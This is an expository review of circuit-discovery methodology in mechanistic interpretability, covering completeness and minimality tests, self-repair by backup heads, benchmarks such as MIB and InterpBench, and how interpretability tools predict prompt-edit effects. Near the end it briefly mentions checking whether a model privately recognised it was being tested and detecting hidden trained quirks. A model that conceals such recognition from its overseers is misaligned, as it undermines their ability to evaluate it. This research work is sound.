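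Repeating a circuit search rarely returns the same full list of edges, but some of the edges may recur. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions appeared in all three repeated searches, compared with 1% to 2% of the edges found in only one condition. Keeping the edges found in most searches raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The paper also found that edges from one frequency band help the other bands almost as much as their own. This also held under zero ablation, where a circuit's advantage on its own band was at most 0.012. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because accuracy in the larger models fell to near chance, which left little room for a difference to appear.

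## Whether a circuit leaves something out

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still omit half of what the model uses. This happens when the model has two routes to the answer and either is enough on its own. Researchers use two different completeness tests to catch such omissions, and a circuit can pass one and fail the other.

### Agreement under every removal

Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it keeps matching the model when researchers remove the same parts from both. Let *C* be the circuit, *M* the full model, *K* any subset of the circuit's parts, and *F* the average score on the task. With "\" meaning "without", the incompleteness score is

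| *F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*) |,

and it has to be small for every *K*. When *K* is empty, this is the gap between the circuit and the full model, so the test includes faithfulness as a special case.

An OR gate shows what the other subsets add. Suppose parts A and B each suffice for the task, so the model scores 1 if at least one works and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Incompleteness |
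|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A} | A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A or B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {A, B} | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful, but once A is gone the model still has B and the circuit has nothing.

A circuit with *n* parts has 2^*n* subsets. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million, and testing each one requires running both the circuit and the model on many prompts. At one second per subset, the full test would take about two years, and it would be infeasible for a circuit of 1,000 edges.

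Wang and colleagues therefore tried ten random subsets, then whole classes of heads (such as all the name movers), then sets built by a greedy search. The random subsets and whole classes all gave small scores. The greedy search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference, so the circuit is not complete by their definition. The sets they list contain four to seven heads from several classes, which makes it hard to say what is missing. The greedy search gave similarly large scores for the naive 13-head circuit, although that circuit had done much worse on random subsets and whole classes.

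The worst case may be larger than 3.09. At each step, the search draws a few heads at random from the rest of the circuit. The printed algorithm then adds to *K* whichever of them changes the *circuit's* score most when removed, without using the model's score. A search that chose heads by the gap between the two scores might find a larger gap.

Ten random subsets are also a small sample. If a quarter of all subsets failed, ten random ones would still all pass about 6% of the time. A random subset of the 26 heads contains about 13, and with that many missing, the circuit and the model may agree only because neither can do the task.

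Later papers have used the test with similar shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) applied it to a circuit in Llama-7B that tracks entities in a text. It used random subsets and four groups of heads, and found that the circuit was not perfectly complete. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) removed only whole classes of heads, which would have missed every failure the greedy search found in the original IOI circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) still uses all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria to evaluate a circuit that adds one to the result of a sum.

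Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. For a part *v*, the score is

| *F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*) |,

which is the change from removing *v* after *K* has already gone. It has to be large for at least one *K*. In the OR circuit {A, B}, removing A alone changes nothing, but removing it after B takes the score from 1 to 0, so A counts as necessary.

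Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness, since a researcher needs only one suitable *K* for each part. One backup name mover qualified because, with all the name movers and negative heads already gone, removing it lowered the circuit's logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's logit difference. The score also doesn't depend on whether removing a part raises or lowers the logit difference. With one negative name mover already gone, removing the other raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07, which gave it a minimality score of 26%.

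### Backup heads and self-repair

The IOI circuit contains something close to an OR gate, since knocking out its three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%. After the knockout, heads that had raised the logit difference slightly became the main contributors to it. The negative name movers also lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it.

Wang and colleagues chose eight of the compensating heads as "backup name movers", using a 2% effect as the cutoff, and describe the choice as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, but one mainly copies the wrong name. The exact selection made little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

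Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that, during factual recall, knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70%. At that rate, if a component adds 2.0 to the logit difference, later components make up 1.4 of the loss and ablation shows an effect of only 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found self-repair across the whole pretraining distribution, not just on specially chosen tasks, even when single heads were ablated. The repair was imperfect and noisy.

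Ablating one component at a time can therefore rank components in the wrong order. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw seems to make no difference, because without it Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But it does make a difference if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit.

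In a language model, the equivalent is to pin some later components at the values they had before the intervention, so that they can't compensate. The backup name movers had a larger effect than the name movers under ordinary scoring, 0.74 against 0.14. The order reversed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues averaged over many sets of patched and pinned components, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. But when they used pinning to search for circuits, pinning every eligible component gave worse circuits on GPT-2 and Llama, and on Qwen3 it improved one score but worsened two others.

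It is debatable whether backup heads belong in the circuit. They seem irrelevant if the circuit is meant to explain the undisturbed model, because they work only after ablation. But if the circuit is meant to predict the effects of ablation, leaving them out gives wrong predictions. The subset test requires including them. In a critique of these metrics on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván call this requirement a design decision that one can argue for or against.

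The choice may be less stark if the backups are never really idle. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a reaction to damage is a fixed influence already present in the intact model. Instead of deleting a component's signal, they changed it by degrees. A dose *λ* of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is a neutral midpoint, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much a later component contributed to the right answer at each dose. Between 1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line,

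*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*.

A component with a negative slope *γ* is called a counterweight. Suppose its own contribution is 1.0 and *γ* is −0.8. In the intact model it contributes 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and seems to do little. At the neutral midpoint it contributes 1.0, so it looks as if it switched on to replace what was lost. A component that really switched on after the loss would contribute a steady amount until the signal had dropped far enough, and then contribute more.

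Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from a task in which four models judge statements true or false. In that task, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well. On IOI, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, all of them counterweights, and three did not. If these results are right, those seven heads also belong in an account of the undisturbed model. But they leave open whether their main results carry over to other tasks.

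### How a search loses half of an OR gate

Most search algorithms rely on noising (patching corrupted activations into a clean run), which can't detect one input of an OR gate while the other is clean. If a greedy search such as ACDC tests input A first, noising A has no effect, so the search leaves it corrupted. Noising input B then removes the answer, so the search keeps B. If the search tests B first, it keeps A instead. Gradient-based methods score each edge while all the others are intact, so both input edges look unimportant and the circuit may lose the whole gate.

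Denoising (patching clean activations into a corrupted run) has the opposite weakness. It finds both inputs of an OR gate but can miss the inputs of an AND gate.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses this asymmetry to sort edges into three types. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Edges that both find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, whose inputs contribute independently. The paper then reports the results of removing edges of each type from GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. The table gives the remaining effect on the output, in KL divergence.

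| Gate | Both edges kept | One edge kept | Neither kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

OR gates mostly joined edges with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND gates tended to join edges with different functions.

The paper also combined noising and denoising in a single search and tested this search with three algorithms on three tasks. At equal sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, the circuits it found were about as faithful as those found by noising alone, and removing them from the model did more damage. They also varied less between runs. On IOI, with 1,000 edges, two circuits differed by about 5 to 90 fewer edges on average, depending on the algorithm.

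The extra damage results partly from how the search scores circuits. In the denoising half, a circuit scores well if the answer stays corrupted when everything outside the circuit is clean. That is nearly the same as removing the circuit from a clean run, which is how the paper measures completeness. The lower variation is more independent evidence that the combined search recovers edges that noising had been selecting between arbitrarily.

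Sorting edges this way mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR if one search returns many more edges than the other. It also can't identify other kinds of interaction, such as XOR.

### Complete after losing a part

Niels and Iván object that a circuit can fail the subset test for completeness, then pass once a node is removed from it. In their example, node A does the task perfectly, and two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel in the full model. The circuit consisting of A and the +1 node gives wrong answers, so it fails the test with nothing removed. Removing the +1 node leaves the circuit {A}, which passes.

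The example relies on zero ablation. Under mean ablation, a node that always outputs +1 would still output +1 after its removal, so the cancellation would remain. But the problem persists if the cancelling parts respond to the prompt. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit difference, B adds 2 and N subtracts 2, each responding separately to the prompt, so the model scores 3. The circuit {A, N} scores 1 and fails. The circuit {A} scores 3, and when A is removed from both, the circuit and the model both score 0. {A} therefore passes, although it leaves out B and N, which are active on every prompt.

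The subset test misses B and N because it removes only parts of the circuit. Removing only B would lower the model's score from 3 to 1 but leave the circuit {A} at 3. Niels and Iván make the same criticism more generally, saying that the metric doesn't show whether adding components would improve the circuit.

They also criticise minimality for testing nodes one at a time. In their example, a circuit of three nodes counts as minimal because removing any one of them makes the answer wrong, yet removing +1 and −1 together leaves it correct. If those two are merged into a single node, the same circuit is no longer minimal. The result therefore depends on how finely researchers divide the network, even though the computation is the same. Testing groups of nodes as well as single ones would fix this example, but it brings back the problem of exponentially many subsets.

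### Removing the circuit instead

The rival definition, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* adopts from earlier work, calls a circuit complete if the task fails when researchers remove the whole circuit and keep only its complement, meaning everything else. This takes one intervention, so there are no subsets to sample. (Attribution graphs have a "completeness score" too, but it measures something else.)

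The paper prefers the complement test because its results are more stable. For circuits found by ACDC, the standard deviation of the subset score was 1.6 with five sampled subsets and 0.6 with 30, compared with 0.13 for the complement test. Lower variance is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the two tests measure the same property, and small examples show that they measure different ones.

| Model | Circuit | Subset agreement | Task fails without the circuit |
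|---|---|---|---|
| A or B suffices | {A} | No | No |
| A or B suffices | {A, B} | Yes | Yes |
| A and B are both needed | {A} | No | Yes |
| A does the task, B and N cancel | {A} | Yes | Yes |

Both tests catch the missing half of an OR gate. In the third row, removing A alone destroys the answer, so the complement test passes a circuit that lacks B. The subset test catches this omission because {A} can't do the task by itself.

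A circuit can also easily pass the complement test because removing it breaks something the model uses for many tasks. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out GPT-2 Small's first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference on IOI, so that MLP alone would pass as a complete circuit for the task.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues address this problem with two scores. The first, which they call "kill", expresses the damage from removing the circuit as a share of the damage from removing all candidate components:

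kill = ( *F*(*M*) − *F*(*M* \ *C*) ) / ( *F*(*M*) − *F*(∅) ).

The second, "net", caps the kill score at 1 and subtracts the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. Its top-ranked heads tended to be the same across tasks, so removing them disrupted much more than the behaviour under study.

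Passing the complement test doesn't make a circuit unique either. If A and B are both needed, for example, {A} and {B} each pass it.

### What it would take to say that nothing important is missing

For subset agreement to support this claim, researchers would have to report the worst gap they found and how hard they searched for it, because an average over random subsets can hide the few with large gaps. Random subsets can still bound how common failures are. If 59 of them all pass, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of subsets fail. Researchers would also have to remove components outside the circuit, alone and in groups, because otherwise they would miss a cancelling pair such as B and N.

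The complement test needs to be paired with a faithfulness test, which can catch missing inputs to AND gates. It also needs controls to show that the damage is specific: measuring performance on other tasks tests whether it is specific to the task, and removing random sets of components of the same size tests whether it is specific to the circuit. Even with these controls, the complement test establishes only that the remaining components can't do the task without the circuit, and they may still contribute when it is present.

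A failed test can also be ambiguous. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* gives two possible reasons for the gaps in its Llama-7B circuit. The circuit may lack heads that the model normally uses, or removing components may have activated backup heads that are otherwise inactive. Pinning later components at their normal values could help separate these explanations, since a pinned head can't compensate for the removal.

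"Important" also needs a threshold, and a threshold applied to each component separately can miss small effects that add up to a large one. GPT-2 Small has 118 attention heads outside the IOI circuit. If each added 0.5% of the logit difference, none would reach the 2% cutoff that Wang and colleagues used for backup heads, but together they would account for 59% of the difference.

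## Tests on models and questions with known answers

A circuit can fail a completeness test because it is missing a head or because the test activated a dormant one. Researchers can look up which is true in a model built around a particular circuit, but not in GPT-2 Small. They can also check the answers to some questions about a model's behaviour by running an experiment.

### Two ways to build a known circuit

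Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues (2023), turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the function of every component is known from the program. The "correct" circuit can still depend on the ablation method. In the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues studied, one edge belonged in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling.

InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) supplies "semi-synthetic" transformers, which are trained to carry out a circuit that a person has chosen. Their weights should resemble an ordinary model's more than compiled weights do, but the training may succeed only approximately. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ten InterpBench circuits, when run alone, matched the full model's answer on 97.33% to 100% of held-out cases.

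Researchers may need to convert even a known circuit before they can use it. InterpBench runs its circuits as sets of nodes, but that paper compares sets of edges. Copying only the benchmark's listed edges can drop signals that would normally leave those nodes, so the researchers kept every outgoing edge of each listed node. For one model, this turned 30 listed edges into 587. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same outputs as the originals, and excluded one task whose conversion they couldn't resolve.

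### What MIB scores

*MIB* mostly tests methods on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed counterfactual prompts that supply the replacement values, so all methods use the same interventions. For IOI, the private test set uses names and objects that aren't in the public data.

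One track of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. For each method, it scores circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. With *f*(*k*) as the normalised faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the edges, the two summary scores are

circuit performance ratio = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*,

circuit-model distance = ∫ | 1 − *f*(*k*) | d*k*,

both taken from *k* = 0 to 1 and approximated by joining the ten points with straight lines. A method can't gain by picking a convenient size, but the formula gives small circuits very little weight. Suppose a method's circuits are worthless (*f* = 0) up to 2% of the edges and perfect (*f* = 1) from 5% onwards. Its distance is 0.019 for the worthless sizes plus 0.015 for the slope between 2% and 5%, or 0.034 in all. In GPT-2 Small, 2% is about 650 edges. A standard algorithm had a distance of 0.03 for that model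 on IOI in the BlackboxNLP shared task, which therefore doesn't tell us whether its small circuits were any good.

Both scores rank methods by how their circuits behave. To test whether a method finds the correct edges, the benchmark includes one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit and reports AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Because true edges are rare, a method can have a high AUROC and still select a poor circuit. Suppose a model has 20 true edges and 10,000 others, and 100 of the others rank above every true edge while the rest rank below. AUROC is then 0.99, but none of the 20 top-ranked edges are in the circuit.

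The other track compares methods for locating a proposed algorithm's variables in a model's activations. The test is whether intervening on the activations a method picks out has the same effect as intervening on the variable in the algorithm.

| Test | Standard of comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Performance ratio and distance | The full model's logit difference | Ranking of search methods |
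| Locating causal variables | The proposed algorithm's response to swaps | Ranking of ways to locate a variable |
| AUROC on the model with a known circuit | The edges built into that model | Correctness of the edge ranking, in that model |
| Recovering a compiled circuit | The edges that the program requires | Correctness of the edges, under a matching ablation |
| Comparing a known circuit with altered copies | A circuit known to be right | Ranking by the score, with one fixed point |

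*MIB* reports that the best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which estimate each edge's effect, and mask optimisation, which learns which edges to keep. Distributed alignment search (DAS) was best at locating variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better for this than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. The paper takes these differences as evidence of real progress.

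The results are good evidence for relative claims, because every method was tested on the same prompts and interventions. But DAS had an advantage, since it searches for directions that produce the correct output when swapped, which is close to what the track measures. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without information about which variable will be tested. The results support using DAS to find a variable a researcher has already specified, but they don't show that the model's computation uses the directions DAS finds.

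### Two rankings of the same circuits

The benchmark compares methods by faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tests the faithfulness metric itself by comparing pairs of circuits of exactly the same size on fourteen tasks. Ten tasks use InterpBench models, whose reference circuits have 72 to 587 edges. The other four use published circuits from pretrained models: IOI (963 edges), Greater-Than (235), Docstring (24) and Acronym (eight attention heads), in which GPT-2 Small predicts the letters of an acronym.

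Each circuit *S* gets two scores, from separate sets of 100 prompts:

*F*(*S*) = − (average KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's),

*Q*(*S*) = share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model.

Agreement includes the model's mistakes. (For Greater-Than, *Q* instead counts any year ending later than the starting one.) The researchers always measure *Q* with replacement values from other prompts, using three donor prompts for each test prompt. They measure *F* with resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation in turn. If *B* is the circuit with the higher *Q* and *W* the one with the lower, KL faithfulness misranks the pair when

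*Q*(*B*) > *Q*(*W*) but *F*(*W*) > *F*(*B*).

They first made the candidate circuits by hand so that the results wouldn't depend on a search algorithm. For each candidate, they replaced between one component and 75% of a reference circuit with the same number of components from outside it. They kept every candidate, however badly it performed. The table gives the share of candidate pairs misranked and the average loss in *Q* among those pairs, in percentage points.

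| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.75) | 24.7% (6.27) | 19.5% (14.99) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.21) | 6.2% (1.09) | 53.4% (25.52) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.46) | 12.7% (3.63) | 18.6% (5.46) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.01) | 20.2% (15.70) | 33.8% (25.48) |
| Ten InterpBench models (range) | 0.7–16.3% (0.12–11.63) | 1.1–21.6% (0.96–23.02) | 8.4–70.2% (2.07–54.92) |

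Random guessing would misrank at most half the pairs on average. Zero ablation did worse than this on Greater-Than and two of the InterpBench models, so picking the circuit with the lower score would have been a better way to get a high *Q*.

The comparisons between an InterpBench reference and its altered copies are the closest to a test against ground truth. Of these 1,769 comparisons, KL misranked 50 (2.8%) under resampling, 84 (4.7%) under mean ablation and 539 (30.5%) under zero ablation. None of the 50 errors under resampling involved a loss of five points or more, but 364 of the 539 under zero ablation did. On one model, KL under zero ablation misranked 71.7% of the comparisons with the reference, with an average loss of 61.29 points.

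The researchers then repeated the comparison on circuits from four search algorithms: EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, which appeared earlier, and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over the edges. With 30 runs per task, the algorithms returned 1,680 circuits, all the same size as the reference. The next table compares distinct circuits that the same algorithm found for the same task.

| Search algorithm | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
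|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, pretrained models | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG, pretrained models | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC, pretrained models | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP, pretrained models | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |
| All four, InterpBench (range) | 2.5–16.2% (0.11–0.34) | 2.4–25.6% (0.23–1.09) | 5.7–51.9% (0.26–6.00) |

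Switching from KL to another output measure didn't help much. Among the discovered circuits for pretrained models, misranking rates under resampling were 18.0% for KL, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for probability difference. On InterpBench, logit difference was much worse than the other two, at 21.7% against 8.7% and 7.4%. The three measures can also agree on the wrong ranking. Across all three ablations, they all favoured the circuit with the lower *Q* in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons (8.5%) on the pretrained models.

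### Small losses and similar candidates

A misranking rate of 24.4% sounds alarming, but most of the losses behind the resampling figures are small.

| Pairs misranked by KL | Median loss in *Q* | Losses of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, pretrained models, resampling | 1.00 | 333 of 2,879 (12%) |
| Hand-made, pretrained models, zero ablation | 14.11 | 10,607 of 16,234 (65%) |
| Discovered, pretrained models, resampling | 0.67 | 36 of 959 (4%) |
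| Discovered, pretrained models, zero ablation | 1.67 | 506 of 2,192 (23%) |
| Discovered, InterpBench, resampling | 0.11 | 2 of 1,310 (0.2%) |

With 100 prompts and three donors each, *Q* on a task like IOI is based on 300 answers, so a difference of 0.67 points is two answers. The paper counts any difference larger than a tiny numerical tolerance. The circuits in many of these pairs could well swap places on another 100 prompts, in which case the "worse" circuit was not really worse. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large losses under zero ablation.

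The rates also depend heavily on which circuits are in the pool. For IOI under resampling, KL misranked 26% of pairs in which both candidates differed from the reference by a single component, but only 6.1% of all pairs. The full pool includes circuits that agree with the model about 99% of the time and others that agree about 48% of the time, and a score rarely misranks such a pair. Simply adding bad circuits to a benchmark can therefore lower its misranking rate.

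A search algorithm usually returns circuits of similar quality, so small errors in either score are enough to reverse their order. This is probably a large part of why discovered circuits have higher rates than hand-made ones. Selecting for a high score could also make faithfulness less reliable, but we can't conclude that from the higher rates alone.

Ties, by contrast, lower the misranking rates, because the paper includes pairs with identical *Q* in the total even though they can never count as misranked. Without ties, the rate for discovered circuits under resampling rises from 18.0% to 21% on the pretrained models and from 8.7% to 14% on InterpBench. KL therefore still ordered most pairs with different *Q* correctly, at least under resampling.

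### Agreement is not the mechanism either

A harder problem is that *Q* is itself a behavioural proxy. The researchers measure it by ablating everything outside the circuit, as they do for faithfulness. They acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and that the ranking failure they found is measured against behaviour.

Under resampling, *F* and *Q* come from the same kind of intervention and differ only in the prompts and the output measure. KL divergence compares whole probability distributions, while *Q* depends only on the top answer, and it isn't obvious that *Q* is the better standard when they disagree. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.52 and "John" 0.48. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.80 and 0.20. The first has a KL divergence of only 0.002 but is wrong by *Q*, because its top answer differs from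 the model's. The second has a divergence of 0.20 but is right by *Q*. It seems unfair to count the lower KL divergence of the first circuit as an error in the metric, because that circuit is much closer to what the model does.

With mean or zero ablation, *F* and *Q* come from different interventions, which test different claims about a circuit. The 53.4% for Greater-Than shows that the two protocols rank circuits differently. It shows that zero ablation is wrong only if the goal is to find the circuit that does best under resampling.

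The InterpBench results are the most direct evidence against treating *Q* as a measure of correctness. On all ten models, the circuits that EAP-IG found had an average *Q* at least as high as the built-in reference's. On one model, the reference scored 97.78% and all the distinct EAP-IG circuits scored 100%. There are two possible explanations, and under both, *Q* isn't enough to establish which circuit is right. Either the reference is the mechanism and *Q* is higher for other circuits, or those circuits capture more of what the model computes, in which case training didn't confine the computation to the intended circuit and the right answer was less well known than claimed.

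The criterion is also not very informative on Docstring, where the published circuit agreed with the model on only 34% of answers. Calling one circuit "better" than another there mostly means it fails slightly less often.

### Restoring the missing context

The paper's explanation for the misranking is context distortion, the change in a circuit's inputs when researchers ablate everything outside it. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference when it receives a constant signal from elsewhere in the model and nothing without it, while another head always adds 2. The first head matters more in the intact model, but zero ablation removes the constant signal, so a circuit with the second head scores higher than one with the first.

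If distortion is to blame, then undoing some of it should correct the ranking. The researchers chose 100 misranked pairs from the search results, 53 with two discovered circuits and 47 with a discovered circuit and the reference. Without altering the circuits, they put back some of the signals that the ablation had replaced. The procedure was as follows:

1. Group the excluded connections by the node that receives them.
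2. Choose 80% of the groups at random and restore the signals they would carry in the intact model on the same prompt.
3. Check whether KL now ranks the circuit with the higher original *Q* first, and do the same for nine more random choices.
4. Repeat with 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the groups, choosing from within the first set that worked at the previous level.
5. Test every successful set on the held-out prompts.

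At least one set reversed the ranking on both groups of prompts in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to reverse it. The median restoration at that level covered one receiving node and 17 connections.

This is good evidence that the ranking of two fixed circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them, but weaker evidence that restoring context makes rankings more accurate. KL had misranked all 100 pairs on both sets of prompts, so any reversal counted as a success. The experiment needed a control that applied the same restorations to pairs KL had ranked *correctly* and counted how many it then misranked. If that number is also high, the experiment shows that rankings change easily, but not that restoring signals corrects them. The researchers say they ran no matched random controls and didn't test whether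 the location of the restored signals matters.

More attempts also make a chance reversal more likely. If each random restoration independently had a one-in-five chance of reversing a ranking, ten attempts would produce at least one reversal 89% of the time. Checking the held-out prompts rules out reversals that depend on particular prompts, but a set of signals can reverse a ranking consistently even if those signals are unrelated to why the ranking was wrong.

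The selection also makes the failures look more serious than they usually are. The researchers required a loss of at least 0.5 points, and the average loss was 3.36, compared with a median of 0.67 among all misranked discovered circuits for pretrained models under resampling. Two Acronym pairs, with losses of 49.56 and 66.33 points, account for about a third of the total loss. The 96% success rate therefore applies only to these cases and doesn't measure how much misranking comes from context distortion.

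Restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself, so the paper doesn't offer restoration as a better faithfulness score. It leaves open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

### Checking explanations of behaviour by experiment

Researchers cannot look up the mechanism of a pretrained model, but they can run the model to check whether changing a prompt changes its behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* builds a test from questions about such changes. The test can check claims about which part of a prompt causes a behaviour, but not claims about the model's internal computation.

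In one example, Gemma-3-27B gave the output range of a function called randomNum(max, min) as 2 to 9 for the inputs 10 and 2, when the real range is 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. After an AI investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the original names were a cause of the mistake.

The researchers automated this process. A language model reads 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and flags surprising behaviour. An agent then runs about 10 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt. The researchers use the results to write claims that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they leave out the cases in between. The false claims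 are plausible because they concern edits the agent chose to test.

A second language model then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true. The test measures whether an interpretability tool improves these estimates. The tools are an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words; and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one.

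| Predicting model | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool worked better than reading the conversation, and two made Gemini perform noticeably worse. The result was the same for a second target model, for all 4,433 unfiltered claims about Gemma, and with more tool calls.

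The tools changed Opus's answers, mostly towards "this edit has no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. Weighted by the number of each, overall accuracy was about 73% without the tool and 72% with it. The autoencoder's descriptions often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims examined. Opus had to infer the causal link from the two appearing together, and it could usually infer it as well from the conversation.

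The null result is evidence against only these three ways of reading activations. The researchers didn't allow patching or steering, because intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment that supplies the answer, so the result isn't evidence about circuits found by intervention. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

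The paper defends testing tools on questions that anyone can answer by editing a prompt. It argues that people most need these tools where no other check exists, for example when a developer is assessing, for a safety report, whether a model privately recognised that it was being tested. A tool's record on checkable questions of the same form gives some indication of how far to trust it when no check is available, and failing on those questions is a bad sign for the harder ones.

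Defenders of the tools can answer that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test by other means. The paper looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. Two older language models, given only a description of the behaviour, named the same cause within three guesses in at least 60% of samples for every case. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that it is often easy to think of a plausible cause, and that researchers need help telling the true cause from other plausible ones.

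### From known cases to unknown ones

Researchers test a method on cases with known answers to learn how it will perform when the answer is unknown. There is some direct evidence on how well these tests predict that performance, and it isn't very encouraging.

Error rates vary widely even among cases with known answers. In the hand-made comparisons under zero ablation, KL misranked 8.4% of pairs on one InterpBench model and 70.2% on another. The error rate on the first model would have been a poor guide to the rate on the second, even though both come from the same benchmark. Results on these models are probably no better a guide to the error rate on GPT-2 Small.

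The ranking of the search algorithms does not carry over from InterpBench to the pretrained models either. EAP-IG's circuits had the highest average *Q* on all ten InterpBench models, but among the pretrained models they came first only on IOI. The difference on Greater-Than was tiny, however, and EAP-IG returned only four distinct circuits for Acronym. Edge-SP averaged between 94% and 100% on the InterpBench models, which did not predict its average of 33% on Acronym, where every other algorithm averaged at least 83%.

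Misranking among discovered circuits was also more common on the pretrained models under all three ablations. Under resampling with KL, for example, the rate was 18.0% against 8.7%. This suggests that InterpBench understates the problem, but the paper rightly does not attribute the gap to the models alone, because the tasks, the candidates and the number of ties also differ.

The clearest failure of transfer involves tools for reading activations. Similar tools had helped earlier researchers find hidden quirks they had trained into models, such as keeping a secret word. According to *Would this change your answer?*, this worked because narrow training leaves traces that stand out. A concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt is probably the secret. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually in the prompt, so nothing stands out. The quirks were valid known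 answers, but finding them is a different task from explaining ordinary behaviour.

The same paper cites a similar drop for Hase and Potts's (2026) method of making a model's written reasoning more faithful. The method gained 35 percentage points on questions with a planted hint, but only two on benchmark questions in general.

Transfer can succeed when the known cases are varied. *Would this change your answer?* also trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits on their own behaviour. The trained models improved on edits to conversations from a different source and on questions with planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. On new claims of the original type, they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8. But these new cases still had checkable answers, which is how the paper could show that the training had transferred.

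Failure on a known case is usually more informative than success, provided that the known case is easier than the real one and the test is fair. If a method can't find a circuit in a small model built to contain one, there is little reason to trust it to find one in Llama. But a mismatched test can make a sound method fail, as happened with Miller and colleagues' compiled circuit. Success shows that a method *can* work, but the real model may have features that the known one lacks, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small.

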